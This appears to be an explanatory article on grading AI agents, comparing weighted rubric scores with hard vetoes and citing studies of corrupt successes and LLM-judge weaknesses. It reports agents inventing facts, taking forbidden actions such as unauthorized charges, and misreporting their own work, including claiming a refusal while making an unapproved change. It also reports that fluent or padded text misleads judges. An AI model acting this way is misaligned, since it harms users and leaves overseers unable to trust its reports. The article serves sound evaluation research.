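# Hard vetoes and weighted scores for disqualifying failures in AI agent evaluation

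## What an agent evaluation adds up, and what one failure can spoil

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by taking a series of actions. It runs searches, opens files, calls other programs and sends messages, and uses the results to choose its next step. To evaluate an agent, someone gives it a task, lets it run and grades the result. The evaluator usually scores several qualities of the work and adds the scores into one number. Developers use that number to compare versions, decide what to release and, increasingly, train the next model.

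Adding up scores works well unless a run contains a failure that makes the whole result useless, such as an invented figure in a financial summary or an unauthorized payment by a customer-service agent. In a sum, that failure is only a deduction, and good marks elsewhere can make up for it. With a hard veto, the evaluator instead declares certain failures disqualifying, and any run that contains one fails, whatever its other scores. The two methods can rank the same two runs differently, even in ordinary cases.

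### One run, from task to grade

Suppose a purchasing manager is considering buying industrial valves from a firm she has never dealt with. She asks a research agent to report on the firm and make a recommendation. The agent searches the web, reads the firm's product pages, its delivery terms and a few trade press articles, and writes a four-page report that ends by advising her to buy. The run's trajectory is the complete record of every action the agent took, everything the environment returned, and everything the agent said.

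Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an agent's trajectory from its outcome, which is the state of the environment when the run ends. A flight-booking agent may finish with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A research agent's outcome is more or less the report itself. Grading the report without checking the rest of the trajectory is a mistake, because a sentence about a safety certificate looks the same whether the agent read about the certificate or made it up.

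The evaluator grades the report against a rubric, which is a list of things to check for the task, called criteria, usually with weights. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how the field uses rubrics, traces the idea to educational measurement, where rubrics were meant to turn a teacher's implicit sense of quality into something another teacher could reproduce. The survey distinguishes analytic rubrics, which score a few broad qualities separately, from atomic ones, which break the work into small yes-or-no propositions. It also separates rubrics that cover only the final output from those that cover the steps leading to it.

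A verifier, which may be a program, a model or a person, then decides from the evidence whether the run met each criterion. Programs are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they tend to reject valid answers that don't match the expected pattern. People are the most trustworthy verifiers but also the slowest. An LLM judge, a language model given grading instructions, falls between the two. It can handle free text but, as Anthropic warns, needs calibration against human experts.

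Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *LifeSearch*, show the whole procedure at scale. Their benchmark has 203 research tasks from everyday life and office work, with about 20 criteria per task. A typical criterion, in the illustrations they give to their annotators, is that the response should state that a certain subscription plan costs 20 dollars a month as of 30 June 2026. An LLM judge marks each criterion pass or fail, and each one carries a weight between 0 and 1. The score for a task is

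score = (sum of the weights of the criteria passed) ÷ (sum of all the weights),

and the benchmark score is the plain average over tasks. This is a weighted score in its simplest form. Where a verifier gives marks between 0 and 1 instead of a pass or fail, each mark multiplies its weight and the rest of the arithmetic stays as it was.

In *LifeSearch*, annotators also label every criterion "must have" or "nice to have". The judge receives the label, but the sum uses only the weight, so a report that misses a must-have loses only that criterion's share of the total. In a task with twenty equally weighted criteria, that share is five points out of 100.

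This is probably fine for Wang and colleagues, who want to rank systems. When people ranked the reports of seven systems on 30 tasks, their order was close to the score's order (a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the purchasing manager has only one report and has to decide whether to act on it. That decision needs a pass mark, a score at or above which the evaluator accepts the run, and that is where a sum can go badly wrong.

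### Two supplier reports

Suppose the agent does the valve task twice, and an evaluator grades each run from 0 to 1 on four criteria. The scores are invented.

Run A produces a fluent report that covers everything the manager asked about. It bases its advice to buy on a current safety certificate, giving a number and an issuing body, but nothing in the trajectory mentions such a certificate. Run B produces a clumsily written report with a thinner argument, and it omits some of what the manager wanted. However, every claim in it comes from a page the agent opened, and it states that the agent found no current certificate and advises the manager to ask the firm for one.

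| Criterion | Weight | Run A: mark | Run A: points | Run B: mark | Run B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual support | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Reasoning | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.175 |
| Clarity | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.75 | | 0.705 |

With a pass mark of 0.70, both runs pass and Run A ranks first. If the manager trusts the ranking, she reads the report with the invented certificate.

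Run A lost 0.25 for the certificate. Run B lost 0.12 on completeness, 0.075 on reasoning and 0.10 on clarity, for a total of 0.295, so its three ordinary shortcomings outweighed Run A's fabrication. Every weighted sum has this property, called compensation, by which a good result on one criterion offsets a bad result on another.

Evaluators often want strengths to compensate for weaknesses. A reader can put up with awkward paragraphs if the content is all there. Anthropic recommends partial credit for tasks with several parts, because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is meaningfully better than one that fails at once. Scoring both agents at zero would throw away useful information. In Run A, however, clarity and completeness do not help the manager once the certificate turns out to be made up. She cannot discard the false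 sentence and use the rest of the report, because the recommendation depended on that sentence.

The fabrication also raised Run A's other marks, so part of its 0.75 comes from the failure itself. A completeness verifier gives credit for the paragraph on safety certification, and a reasoning verifier gives credit because the advice does follow from the premises.

Real graders can easily behave this way, and for good reasons. *DeepResearchEval* (2026), a framework for testing research agents, tells the judge of report quality not to evaluate factual accuracy, because a separate system does that. DeepResearch Bench, a widely used test of the same kind, has a similar division. According to *FS-Researcher* (2026), one part of the benchmark scores the quality of the report, while another extracts each statement that comes with a web address, fetches the page and decides whether it supports the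 statement. This separation is good practice because a judge is easier to calibrate when it has one question to answer instead of five. The support score still contains the information about Run A's certificate, which is lost only when someone combines that score with others into a total.

Anthropic lists three ways to score a task: weighted, where the combined score has to reach a threshold; binary, where every check has to pass; and a hybrid of the two. AgentEvals' *Verdicts*, the documentation of one evaluation format, describes a simple hybrid in which the evaluator marks a criterion as required, and a zero on it fails the run regardless of the total.

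### False, unsupported, forbidden, or merely poor

People tend to call Run A's certificate a hallucination, and the word blurs distinctions that an evaluator needs. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives two established senses: output that contradicts real-world knowledge, and output that diverges from the prompt or the material the model had in front of it. Agents add a further kind of failure, because they act as well as write. And plenty of runs are simply not very good. In the valve task the four cases look like this:

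| Failure | Example | What a verifier has to examine |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | The report gives a delivery time of two weeks, and the firm takes six | The facts, from a source independent of the agent |
| Unsupported claim | The report cites a certificate that appears nowhere in what the agent read | The trajectory up to the moment of the claim |
| Forbidden action | The agent emails the firm, although the manager told it to keep the enquiry confidential | The trajectory and the list of prohibitions |
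| Poor result | The report omits spare-part prices and is hard to follow | The report and the request |

Being false and being unsupported are separate faults in a claim, though people confuse them more often than any other pair. If the firm's website displays a certificate that expired last month and the agent repeats what it read, the claim is false but supported. If the agent writes that a certificate exists without looking, and one happens to exist, the claim is true but unsupported. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) states formally that evidence failing to establish a claim is a strictly weaker condition than evidence contradicting it. A label applied to any unsupported claim will therefore catch answers that a label for factual error misses. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), which tests how research agents revise their reports, uses this distinction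 in its grading by having an LLM judge classify each claim as supported, contradicted or insufficiently evidenced.

An answer can also pass a correctness check and still contain made-up claims. *Orbit AI* (2026), an evaluation of agents that answer questions from company documents, notes that a response may include unsupported claims alongside the expected values. An answer can also be faithful to its evidence but wrong or incomplete, for instance when it admits to a gap that the agent could have filled. Run B's sentence about the missing certificate may be an example, and it rightly loses points for completeness but not for support.

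*Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) defines support by the evidence available in the agent's own execution, so a claim is unsupported if nothing the agent had observed by the time it made the claim backs it up. The paper gives the example of a statement that an account exceeded its limit. To check that, a verifier needs the account value, the limit that applies, and the units and dates of both. Finding the same two numbers in the record isn't enough, since they are equally compatible with the account being under its limit. An unsupported claim is a problem even when it's true, because the manager can't tell a lucky guess from a finding, and an agent that guessed right about this firm will guess about the next one too.

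An agent can take a forbidden action without saying anything false. In an illustrative refund task from Anthropic's guide, the agent must verify the customer's identity and refund no more than 100. If it skips the identity check but pays a genuine customer the correct amount, the ticket is resolved, the refund is processed and every statement is true. This is a corrupt success, a run that reaches the right end state but breaks a rule or misinforms the user on the way. Evaluators can detect it only by checking the trajectory. The same guide also advises that it is often better to grade what the agent produced than the path it took, because agents find valid routes that nobody anticipated. The two approaches are in slight tension, but they are compatible if evaluators check the path only for real prohibitions and preconditions, not for a preferred order of steps.

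The remaining case is a poor result, which weighted scores are meant to handle. Run B's prose is poor, but nobody would want to veto the run for it.

### The driving test

The British car driving test has a hard veto. According to the government's page *Driving test faults and your result*, a candidate passes with no more than 15 driving faults and no serious or dangerous faults. A dangerous fault involves actual danger to the candidate, the examiner, the public or property. A serious fault is potentially dangerous, and the *Guide to assessment and marking*, which the driving-test agency publishes for its examiners, also includes any breach of the law, such as driving through a red light. One serious fault fails the candidate, however well they drive the rest of the test.

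Under the examiners' guide, an examiner decides whether a fault belongs in that class by imagining that the rest of the drive was perfect and considering whether "this fault and this fault alone" would fail the candidate. Run A's fault meets this test, since its report is perfect on every other criterion and the manager still can't use it.

The same guide shows that one type of mistake can vary in severity depending on the circumstances. Its example is a candidate pulling out at a junction. If the candidate looks but misjudges the distance of an approaching car and makes it slow down without compromising safety, that is a driving fault. Pulling out without effective observation, unaware of anyone who might be there, is a serious fault. If the examiner has to step in to prevent a collision, it is a dangerous fault. An evaluator who vetoed every factual error by an agent, regardless of the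 circumstances, would reject a report for a misprinted postcode.

Minor faults still count. A candidate who makes sixteen of them fails the test, and the examiner may treat a habitual fault, such as never checking the mirrors, as serious. The examiner also assesses some things that don't affect the result, such as fuel-efficient driving, according to the official guide to results, *Car driving test*. The test therefore combines a veto, a limit on accumulated minor faults, and feedback that has no effect on the result.

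The comparison with the driving test has limits. The test counts faults and gives no points for merit, so it has no weighted score and doesn't show how to combine one with a veto. The examiner also watches the drive from inside the car, while an agent is usually graded afterwards from a long record, quite often with a language model reading it. The UK's AI Security Institute increasingly analyses transcripts of its evaluations as well as reporting how often agents succeed, partly because a bug in the set-up can make an agent look weaker than it is.

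An evaluator who wants to treat the invented certificate the way an examiner treats a red light must therefore decide which failures deserve a veto and which only a deduction, and whether the veto has to sit outside the score or a heavier weight on factual support would have the same effect. The evaluator also needs to know how a verifier can find an invented certificate in a report that reads well, and what happens when the verifier is wrong. A verifier can let a disqualifying failure pass (a missed failure) or reject a run that contained none (a false veto). The best judge that Wang and colleagues tested agreed with human experts on about 84% of individual criteria. One wrong verdict in a sum of twenty criteria moves the total by a few points, but a wrong verdict that carries a veto decides the run.

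## Checking how much a weighted score hides

Evaluators who already use a weighted score can check it by having a reviewer reread a sample of the runs that passed and mark any with a disqualifying failure as failed. Comparing the new success rates with the old ones shows how many bad runs had passed and whether the score ranked the agents in the wrong order.

Suppose the purchasing manager's company is choosing between two versions of its research agent, and each version has written 100 supplier reports. (These numbers are also invented.) The first version passed on 80 and the second on 70. A reviewer reads all 150 accepted reports alongside their trajectories and finds that the recommendation rests on an invented fact in 24 of the first version's reports and 7 of the second's. The first version loses 30% of its passes and is left with 56 acceptable reports, while the second has 63 and is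 now ahead. With 100 runs each, a seven-point lead could easily be chance, so the company has learned more about how often each version succeeds than about which is better.

The reviewer can skip the rejected reports because a veto can only turn a pass into a fail. It helps to hide the original scores from whoever regrades. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites an experiment in which a warning did not reduce the overall influence of earlier scores on LLM judges, and people are probably influenced too. A small sample gives only a rough estimate. For example, five bad runs among 50 accepted ones are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 22%.

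Some rubrics make a first check easier because they already label the most important items. *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of agents that answer legal questions, gives each rubric item a value of one, two or three points. It then separates answers that miss only lower-value items from those that miss a three-point item. Misses on three-point items make up a large share of every model's failures. The must-have labels in Wang and colleagues' benchmark would support the same split. However, these labels can identify only missing items, not invented ones, so someone still has to read the trajectories.

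### Corrupt successes in customer service

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reports an audit of this kind on tau-bench, a benchmark in which an agent is given a written policy and a set of tools to deal with a simulated customer. Customers in the retail tasks want to cancel, change or return orders, while those in the airline tasks make requests about bookings, changes, cancellations and refunds. The agents were GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3, with four trials per task and a customer simulated by GPT-4.1.

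Tau-bench decides success largely from the state of the database at the end, with some checks on particular actions and statements. Cao and colleagues kept that verdict and added an LLM judge, GPT-5, which received the policy, the task's reference answer and the full transcript. In their framework, Procedure-Aware Evaluation, the judge applies four checks of integrity and two of how well the agent served the customer:

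| Check | What the judge decides | A failure from the airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Policy compliance | Whether the agent's actions followed the rules | It changed a destination airport, which the policy forbids |
| Policy faithfulness | Whether its statements about the rules were right | It described a 48-hour free cancellation window that doesn't exist |
| Execution consistency | Whether its claims about its actions match what it did | The customer confirmed an action and the agent never carried it out |
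| Data faithfulness | Whether the facts it gave match what the tools returned | It quoted a total of $282 when the tool results implied $542 |
| Intent adherence | Whether it respected the customer's stated wishes | The customer agreed to pay $69 and the agent charged $209 |
| Question fulfilment | Whether it answered each direct question or explained why not | It transferred the customer to a human with a question still open |

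Each check gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The gated result multiplies them all together with the benchmark's own verdict:

gated success = success × compliance × policy faithfulness × execution × data faithfulness × intent × questions answered.

A single zero makes the product zero, so a run counts only if it reached the right end state and passed all six checks. Runs that reached the right end state but failed at least one check are the corrupt successes.

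| Agent and domain | Success rate | Gated success rate | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% |

In retail, Mistral-Large-3 has a higher ordinary success rate than Kimi-K2-Thinking but a clearly lower gated one. GPT-5 stays first throughout, and the airline order doesn't change. The checks have a larger effect on consistency. GPT-5 succeeded on all four trials in 58% of retail tasks, but in only 24% once the checks applied, and the other two agents fell to 4% and 3%. GPT-5 still had at least one clean success in 87% of retail tasks, compared with 92% without the checks, so it could usually do the task properly but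 often didn't.

One airline case shows how a run like this gets full marks. A customer with a delayed flight insisted that she was a Gold member and wanted compensation to match. The agent looked up her profile, which listed her as a regular member, then transferred her to a human colleague with a summary describing her as a Gold member. The benchmark checked that the agent had looked up the profile and had not changed the database, and it passed both checks. In another case, Kimi-K2-Thinking rebooked a passenger on the right flights but told him that the second one left at 5 p.m., when the tool had returned 11 p.m.

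The researchers read all 131 airline runs that the judge had flagged as corrupt successes and confirmed 93.8% of the flags for GPT-5, 94.4% for Kimi-K2-Thinking and 95.2% for Mistral-Large-3. These percentages are the judge's precision, the share of its flags that were correct. The false flags included an explicit refusal that the judge had misclassified as an approval. Removing the false flags would lower Mistral-Large-3's 78% only slightly, to about 74%. A separate check of 150 randomly chosen error findings confirmed 134. For forbidden actions, the researchers also compared the agent's tool calls with the expected ones, which confirmed 155 of 171 flags.

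All this validation covers only what the judge flagged. Cao and colleagues don't report reading the successes it cleared, so its recall (the share of real violations it caught) is unknown, and the true corrupt share could be higher. This matters particularly for GPT-5, which was both the judge and one of the agents. If it missed its own kinds of mistake more often than those of other models, part of its lead would come from the judging, and high precision wouldn't rule that out.

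On the other hand, the gate treats every violation alike, regardless of severity. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest grading violations by risk. In some flagged runs, Kimi-K2-Thinking said that basic economy tickets can't be modified and left out the exception for cabin upgrades. In others, GPT-5 transferred a customer to a human unnecessarily. A driving examiner asking whether each fault alone should fail the candidate would probably let several of these go. The range of 27 to 78% is the share of successes with at least one violation on this particular list, so a shorter list would give a smaller share.

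Reading the runs also exposed faults in the test. In one run, GPT-5 correctly refused a series of requests from a customer with a family emergency, then offered her a new booking within the rules. The simulated customer accepted and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to make the booking. If it had, the benchmark would have failed the run for changing the database. The judge flagged both the missing booking and the agent's earlier attempt to transfer the customer after she had refused. Only the attempted transfer was a real violation by the agent, and an auditor who just counted flags would have missed that.

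The baseline in this study is success judged by outcome, without weights, so the fall from 0.68 to 0.16 measures what an outcome check omits and doesn't test weighted sums. A weighted rubric that included data faithfulness would have deducted points for the false Gold membership, but the run could still have passed, depending on the weight and the pass mark.

### A score that rose while critical failures barely moved

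The closest evidence for a weighted sum comes from *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (Kim, Lee and Cheon, 2026). They built a system that explains the results of Korean health checkups and tested it on 120 questions, each combining several requests. For example, a person might ask to see their blood pressure trend, whether it is worrying, and what to change in their daily life. One configuration sent each question to a single specialised agent, while the other ran several agents in parallel and merged their answers.

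LLM judges graded every answer from 0 to 2 on seven criteria, including numerical accuracy, medical safety and usefulness, and combined the marks into a weighted total out of 2. They also recorded critical failures, such as a wrong test value, an abnormal result described as normal, or a prescription. Kim and colleagues kept this record separate so that averaging wouldn't hide these failures.

The weighted total rose from 1.695 with a single agent to 1.797 with several, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.027), and three further judges also found a significant rise. But the number of answers containing a critical failure fell only from 18 to 16 out of 120. The gains came from usefulness, consistency and covering every part of the question. Medical safety did not change significantly under any of the four judges, and numerical accuracy improved under only one.

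Numerical accuracy has a weight of 0.167, so a zero on it lowers the total by 0.33 points out of 2. An answer that gets a patient's test value wrong but is perfect on everything else scores about 1.67, roughly the average for the single-agent system. Numerical accuracy and medical safety already counted for 1.25 times as much as the other criteria, but this made very little difference, since the improvement would have been 0.109 with equal weights instead of 0.103.

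The improvement itself seems to be real. Two human evaluators, working separately, preferred the multi-agent answer in 66.7% and 68.3% of cases. But neither had clinical training, and the multi-agent answers were about a third longer. Among the 22 pairs of similar length, one evaluator preferred the multi-agent answer 13 times and the other 11 times, about what one might expect by chance.

The counts of 18 and 16 are also too small to prove that the failure rate stayed the same. Treating the two sets of answers as independent gives a rough 95% interval for the change, from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 7. The mix of failures changed more than the total. Invented numbers fell from six to two, while results placed in the wrong category rose from three to seven, trends described in the wrong direction rose from none to four, and answers that named or dosed a medication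 rose from none to two. Someone deciding whether to release this system would want to see these counts, which the weighted total doesn't include.

### Missed by the judge, or outweighed in the sum

In the health-checkup study, the judge detected the failures, but the weighted score hid them. A fluent falsehood can also pass because the judge misses it, in which case the weights make no difference.

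*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) describes how three language models did on the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on public procurement disputes. In the written part, a candidate drafts a judgment and needs at least 50 points out of 100 and no cardinal errors to pass, so the exam has both a score and a hard veto. The official examining committee gave the three judgments 37, 30 and 8 points. GPT-4o graded the same judgments with the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis in its prompt, and gave them 88, 90 and 85.

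Most of the gap comes from substance. For the use of legal provisions, the committee gave all three models 0 out of 30 points, while GPT-4o gave each of them 28. The committee found citations of nonexistent provisions and real provisions applied to the wrong issue. A veto based on GPT-4o's verdicts would probably have changed nothing, because GPT-4o largely missed the errors that should have triggered it.

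Karp and colleagues conclude that the automatic examiner "consistently overvalued stylistic conformity and verbosity". Their data only partly support this. GPT-4o gave its highest mark to the longest text, at over 3,500 words, but only by two points. It also gave 85 to a text that the committee found too terse to follow, and 8 out of 10 for language where the committee gave 3. This looks more like leniency towards any text structured like a judgment than a preference for good prose. There were only three texts, nobody varied their style or length, and the committee knew that AI systems had written them. Polish had some effect on people too, since the judgments looked legally valid at first glance even to the committee.

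A bar exam in Thailand provides an example of the opposite kind. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), one essay reached the correct conclusion without citing the section of the law that one human examiner called decisive. GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro both flagged the missing section but still placed the essay in the tier for a correct answer with acceptable reasoning. That placement may have been right, since a second human examiner thought the section was implicit in the reasoning. The disagreement was about how much the omission should lower the score, and more careful reading wouldn't settle it.

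An auditor can tell the two cases apart by checking the original mark for the criterion that the failure violated. If the judge gave full marks for factual support to a report with an invented certificate, it missed the fabrication and needs better evidence, better instructions or a replacement. If it gave zero and the report still passed, the weighted sum hid the failure and a veto would fix the problem. This happened with Run A, which got zero for factual support but passed with 0.75. In tau-bench, the original check didn't examine most of what the agent told the customer, so a veto on those statements would first need a new check.

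### Holding the truth fixed and changing the polish

It is hard to tell from ordinary scores whether good presentation misleads judges, because better agents may also write more. In *Legal Research Bench*, models with longer answers tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of about 0.7), apparently because more capable models wrote more. GPT-5.5 was an exception, coming second with some of the shortest answers. A judge that favored long answers on this benchmark would still often be right. To isolate the effect of presentation, an experimenter has to change it while keeping the content the same.

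*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) did this with fluency. Judges saw answers to factual questions together with the reasoning behind them. In one condition, the researchers left the answers unchanged but interrupted the reasoning with four true statements, and almost every judge accepted significantly fewer answers. The researchers infer that natural fluency leads judges to accept wrong answers. The acceptance rate also includes right answers, so some of the fall may have come from judges rejecting right answers because the reasoning was untidy. That would still be an effect of presentation on the verdict.

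*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) held an image, a question and an answer fixed and varied only the accompanying explanation. On average, ordinary plausible explanations shifted the judges' verdicts about as much as explanations written to persuade. An agent that fills a gap in its research with a reasonable-sounding paragraph can therefore mislead a judge without intending to.

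LLM judges seem to mark answers down for expressing doubt. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that every judge tested, including GPT-4o, was biased against answers with phrases marking how sure the writer was, and that the bias was stronger when those phrases expressed uncertainty. According to a summary of this work in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), human readers didn't penalise such phrases. These are older judges, but in grading supplier reports the same bias could favour Run A, which confidently made up a current certificate, over Run B, which told the manager that it had found none.

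A model's internal confidence, which is distinct from a confident tone, might serve as a warning sign of critical failures. In *The Confident Liar*, Keramati, Cheok and colleagues (2026) had two agents debate how to score essays and short answers, and recorded the probability that the model assigned to each word fragment as it wrote. A judge scored the reasoning and separately flagged critical failures. Confidence separated flagged from unflagged reasoning fairly well for the agent that built the argument (0.804, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), but much less well for the agent that criticised it (0.634). They observed confidence and did not manipulate it, so the results don't show how a confident tone affects a judge.

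The effect of answer length depends on the judge. *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025) tested how small open models chose between a true answer and a persuasive false one at various lengths. Once answers passed 120 words, Mistral 7B began to choose the false ones more often again, while Phi-4 14B stayed comparatively steady.

One can also reverse the experiment, keeping the style fixed and damaging the substance. *DREAM* (2026) compared sound research reports with equally fluent versions containing circular arguments or unsupported claims. The report-quality score from DeepResearch Bench fell by about 9% on average, and several flawed reports outscored the sound ones. *DREAM*'s own metric, designed to probe reasoning, fell by about 40%. Since the DeepResearch Bench score covers overall quality, a small fall could mean that the judge saw the flaw and gave it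 little weight. Where the flawed report scored higher, the judge more likely missed the flaw. *ReFACT* (2025) asked models to tell scientific text from a confabulated version, and GPT-4o was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It also had more trouble locating a swapped name or term than an inserted negation, and an invented certificate number is more like a swapped term.

### How well current judges resist

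GPT-4o dates from 2024, and several newer results are better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) gave five judges pairs of answers in which one was the other plus filler, and pairs in which one was complete and the other cut short. A judge that simply likes length would prefer the longer answer in both kinds of pair. The Claude model slightly preferred the unpadded answer (a bias of −0.12, where positive values mean a preference for padding) and chose the complete answer over the truncated one 96% of the time. All five judges could recognise when the longer answer was more complete. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) classifies the mistakes judges make on research reports. It attributes only 7.7% of them to mistaking length and layout for quality, and another 7.7% to treating true facts as fabricated.

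So crude padding looks like a smaller problem than it used to be. Dense information may be a larger one, since the same paper reports that tables and figures can impress a judge that hasn't checked whether the numbers are right or traceable. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that judges of answers about images similarly favoured the more informative answer even when it was wrong. Those judges were over 65% accurate on a dataset where the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs. When the researchers raised that share to half, accuracy dropped to slightly above chance. A judge's overall accuracy therefore depends on how often the more impressive answer in the sample is also the correct one, and an auditor should deliberately include cases where it isn't.

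A good average can also hide which way a judge errs. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compared 60 judges, each a combination of model, prompt and rating scale, and on average they classified 96.5% of answers correctly. On the answers where nearly all the judges agreed, some judges erred only by accepting bad answers and others only by rejecting good ones. GPT-5.5 was among the strictest and Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most lenient. More detailed prompts made judges stricter. Two judges with the same accuracy could therefore produce very different results when their verdicts are used as vetoes.

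A judge's accuracy also depends on the material it is given. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge with the true source document caught 92.3% of errors in one test, but it also raised 7.5 false alarms for each answer that contained no error. Supplying a record can make a judge miss more errors if it relies on the record too heavily. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, judges that could detect out-of-date documents from the texts alone missed some of them when they also received an incomplete record. Warning GPT-5.5 and Gemini about the record, or presenting it as less authoritative, restored most or all of the missed detections. Claude recovered seven of eight, although that result wasn't statistically significant, and the false alarms returned for all three models. The study is small, with 24 pairs of cases, but it suggests that the judges switched from relying on the record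 to relying on the texts instead of weighing the two item by item.

An evaluator can test a judge on the audited runs. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) includes a prompt that lengthens an answer with relevant but redundant sentences and forbids new information. If the evaluator applies it to a report that survived the audit, the mark should not change, because the longer report contains the same facts. The evaluator can also replace one supported fact with an invented one in the same style, then check the mark for factual support before looking at the total. If that mark doesn't fall, the judge has missed the invention. If it falls and the report still passes, the weights have allowed a report with an invented fact to pass.

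## Deciding which failures disqualify

The reviewer who reread the supplier reports failed every run that contained a disqualifying failure, but she decided which failures were disqualifying as she went along. Another reviewer might have chosen differently. Before an evaluator can build a veto into the scoring, someone has to write a list of the specific failures that trigger it.

Most failures shouldn't disqualify a run. Candidates for disqualification come from audited runs, the agent's instructions, and the rules that bind a person doing the same job. An evaluator can sort them into three groups: vetoes, heavy deductions that fail a middling run but not an excellent one, and ordinary deductions, which a weighted score already handles.

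### Five questions for each failure

1. Can anyone undo the harm?
2. Would the user notice the failure before relying on the result?
3. Can good work elsewhere in the run repair it?
4. Was it in the agent's control?
5. Can a verifier detect it reliably enough?

The type of action gives a first indication of whether its harm can be undone. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts a financial agent's possible actions into twelve classes. Drafting a memo or recommending a decision is fully reversible, but releasing a wire transfer or filing a report with a regulator is not. Reversibility also depends on the environment. In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) classes deleting a file as irreversible because the cloud drive in the tests has no restore operation.

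Some harm remains even when a tool can reverse the action. In one task from *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026), an agent needs an advisory board's approval before it advances a change to a company's systems. If the agent skips that step, anyone can reset the database field afterwards, but the agent still acted without approval. Similarly, a payment made without authorization is still unauthorized if the money is returned the next day.

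Users notice a missing section at once but are much less likely to notice an invented certificate number. In *How2Everything*, Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) paid people to look for serious failures in written instructions. In early rounds, many of them overlooked indisputable failures because the text read well. A busy purchasing manager would probably overlook more.

To decide whether a failure is repairable by other work, the evaluator can assume, as a driving examiner would, that the rest of the run was perfect. For example, if a manager could delete one sentence from an agent's report and use the rest, the failure is repairable.

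An agent's control over a failure is a matter of degree. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested agents that couldn't see the facts they needed to apply a rule, and human reviewers found violations in 286 of 300 risky runs. When the prompt included the general rules but still withheld the facts, violations fell to 122 of 300. So an agent that knows a rule exists can often avoid breaking it, even with incomplete information. The purpose of the evaluation also matters. The manager can't use a report that breaches a rule, whoever is at fault, but someone comparing two agents shouldn't blame either for lacking information that the test withheld.

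If no verifier can detect a failure reliably, the evaluator should have a person review suspected cases until a better check exists, because a failure such as an unauthorized payment is just as serious when it is hard to detect.

A failure deserves a veto if the agent could have avoided it, a verifier can find it, other work can't repair it, and either nobody can undo the harm or the user wouldn't notice in time. If the result is still usable but the user would have to correct or recheck something first, the failure gets a heavy deduction. If the user could reasonably leave the failure uncorrected, it gets an ordinary deduction.

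### Eight failures, sorted

| Failure | Can anyone undo it? | Would the user notice? | Can other work repair it? | In the agent's control? | Can a verifier detect it? | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation in a footnote that nothing depends on | Yes | Probably not | Yes | Yes | Yes, from the sources the agent opened | Heavy deduction |
| Invented figure that carries the conclusion | Only until someone acts on it | No | No | Yes | Usually, by tracing the figure | Veto |
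| False report that tests passed | Only until someone uses the code | No | No | Yes | Yes, from the test log | Veto |
| Payment without authorization | No | Not in time | No | Yes | Yes, from payments and approvals | Veto |
| Rounding error that changes no decision | Yes | Perhaps | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ordinary deduction |
| True statement with no evidence in the record | Usually | No | Only if the conclusion doesn't need it | Yes | Usually | Heavy deduction, or a veto if the conclusion needs it |
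| Message sent to the wrong colleague | Partly, with a correction | Not in time | Only if the contents are harmless | Yes | Yes, from the mail log | Heavy deduction, or a veto if the message is confidential |
| Breach of a rule that depends on facts hidden from the agent | Varies | Varies | Varies | Barely | Yes, if the verifier has the facts | Reject the run, but don't blame the agent |

The footnote is the hardest failure to classify. The manager can delete it, but one invented citation gives her reason to recheck all the others, so an ordinary deduction seems too light. In a court filing, the same footnote would deserve a veto. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026), a theoretical framework without test results, similarly argues that a wrong date matters moderately in a search index but can be critical when it determines a filing deadline.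 Each use of the agent therefore needs its own list of disqualifying failures.

Rounding errors need a similar exception. Reporting a supplier's profit margin of 4.96% as 5% is usually harmless, but not if the company buys only from suppliers with a margin of at least 5%.

For the false test report, the verifier should read the test log and ignore the agent's account of the tests. Khurdi found that one family of models made the unapproved system change while saying it had refused. Anyone grading those runs from the transcript would have recorded safe refusals, and only comparing the database before and after exposed the change.

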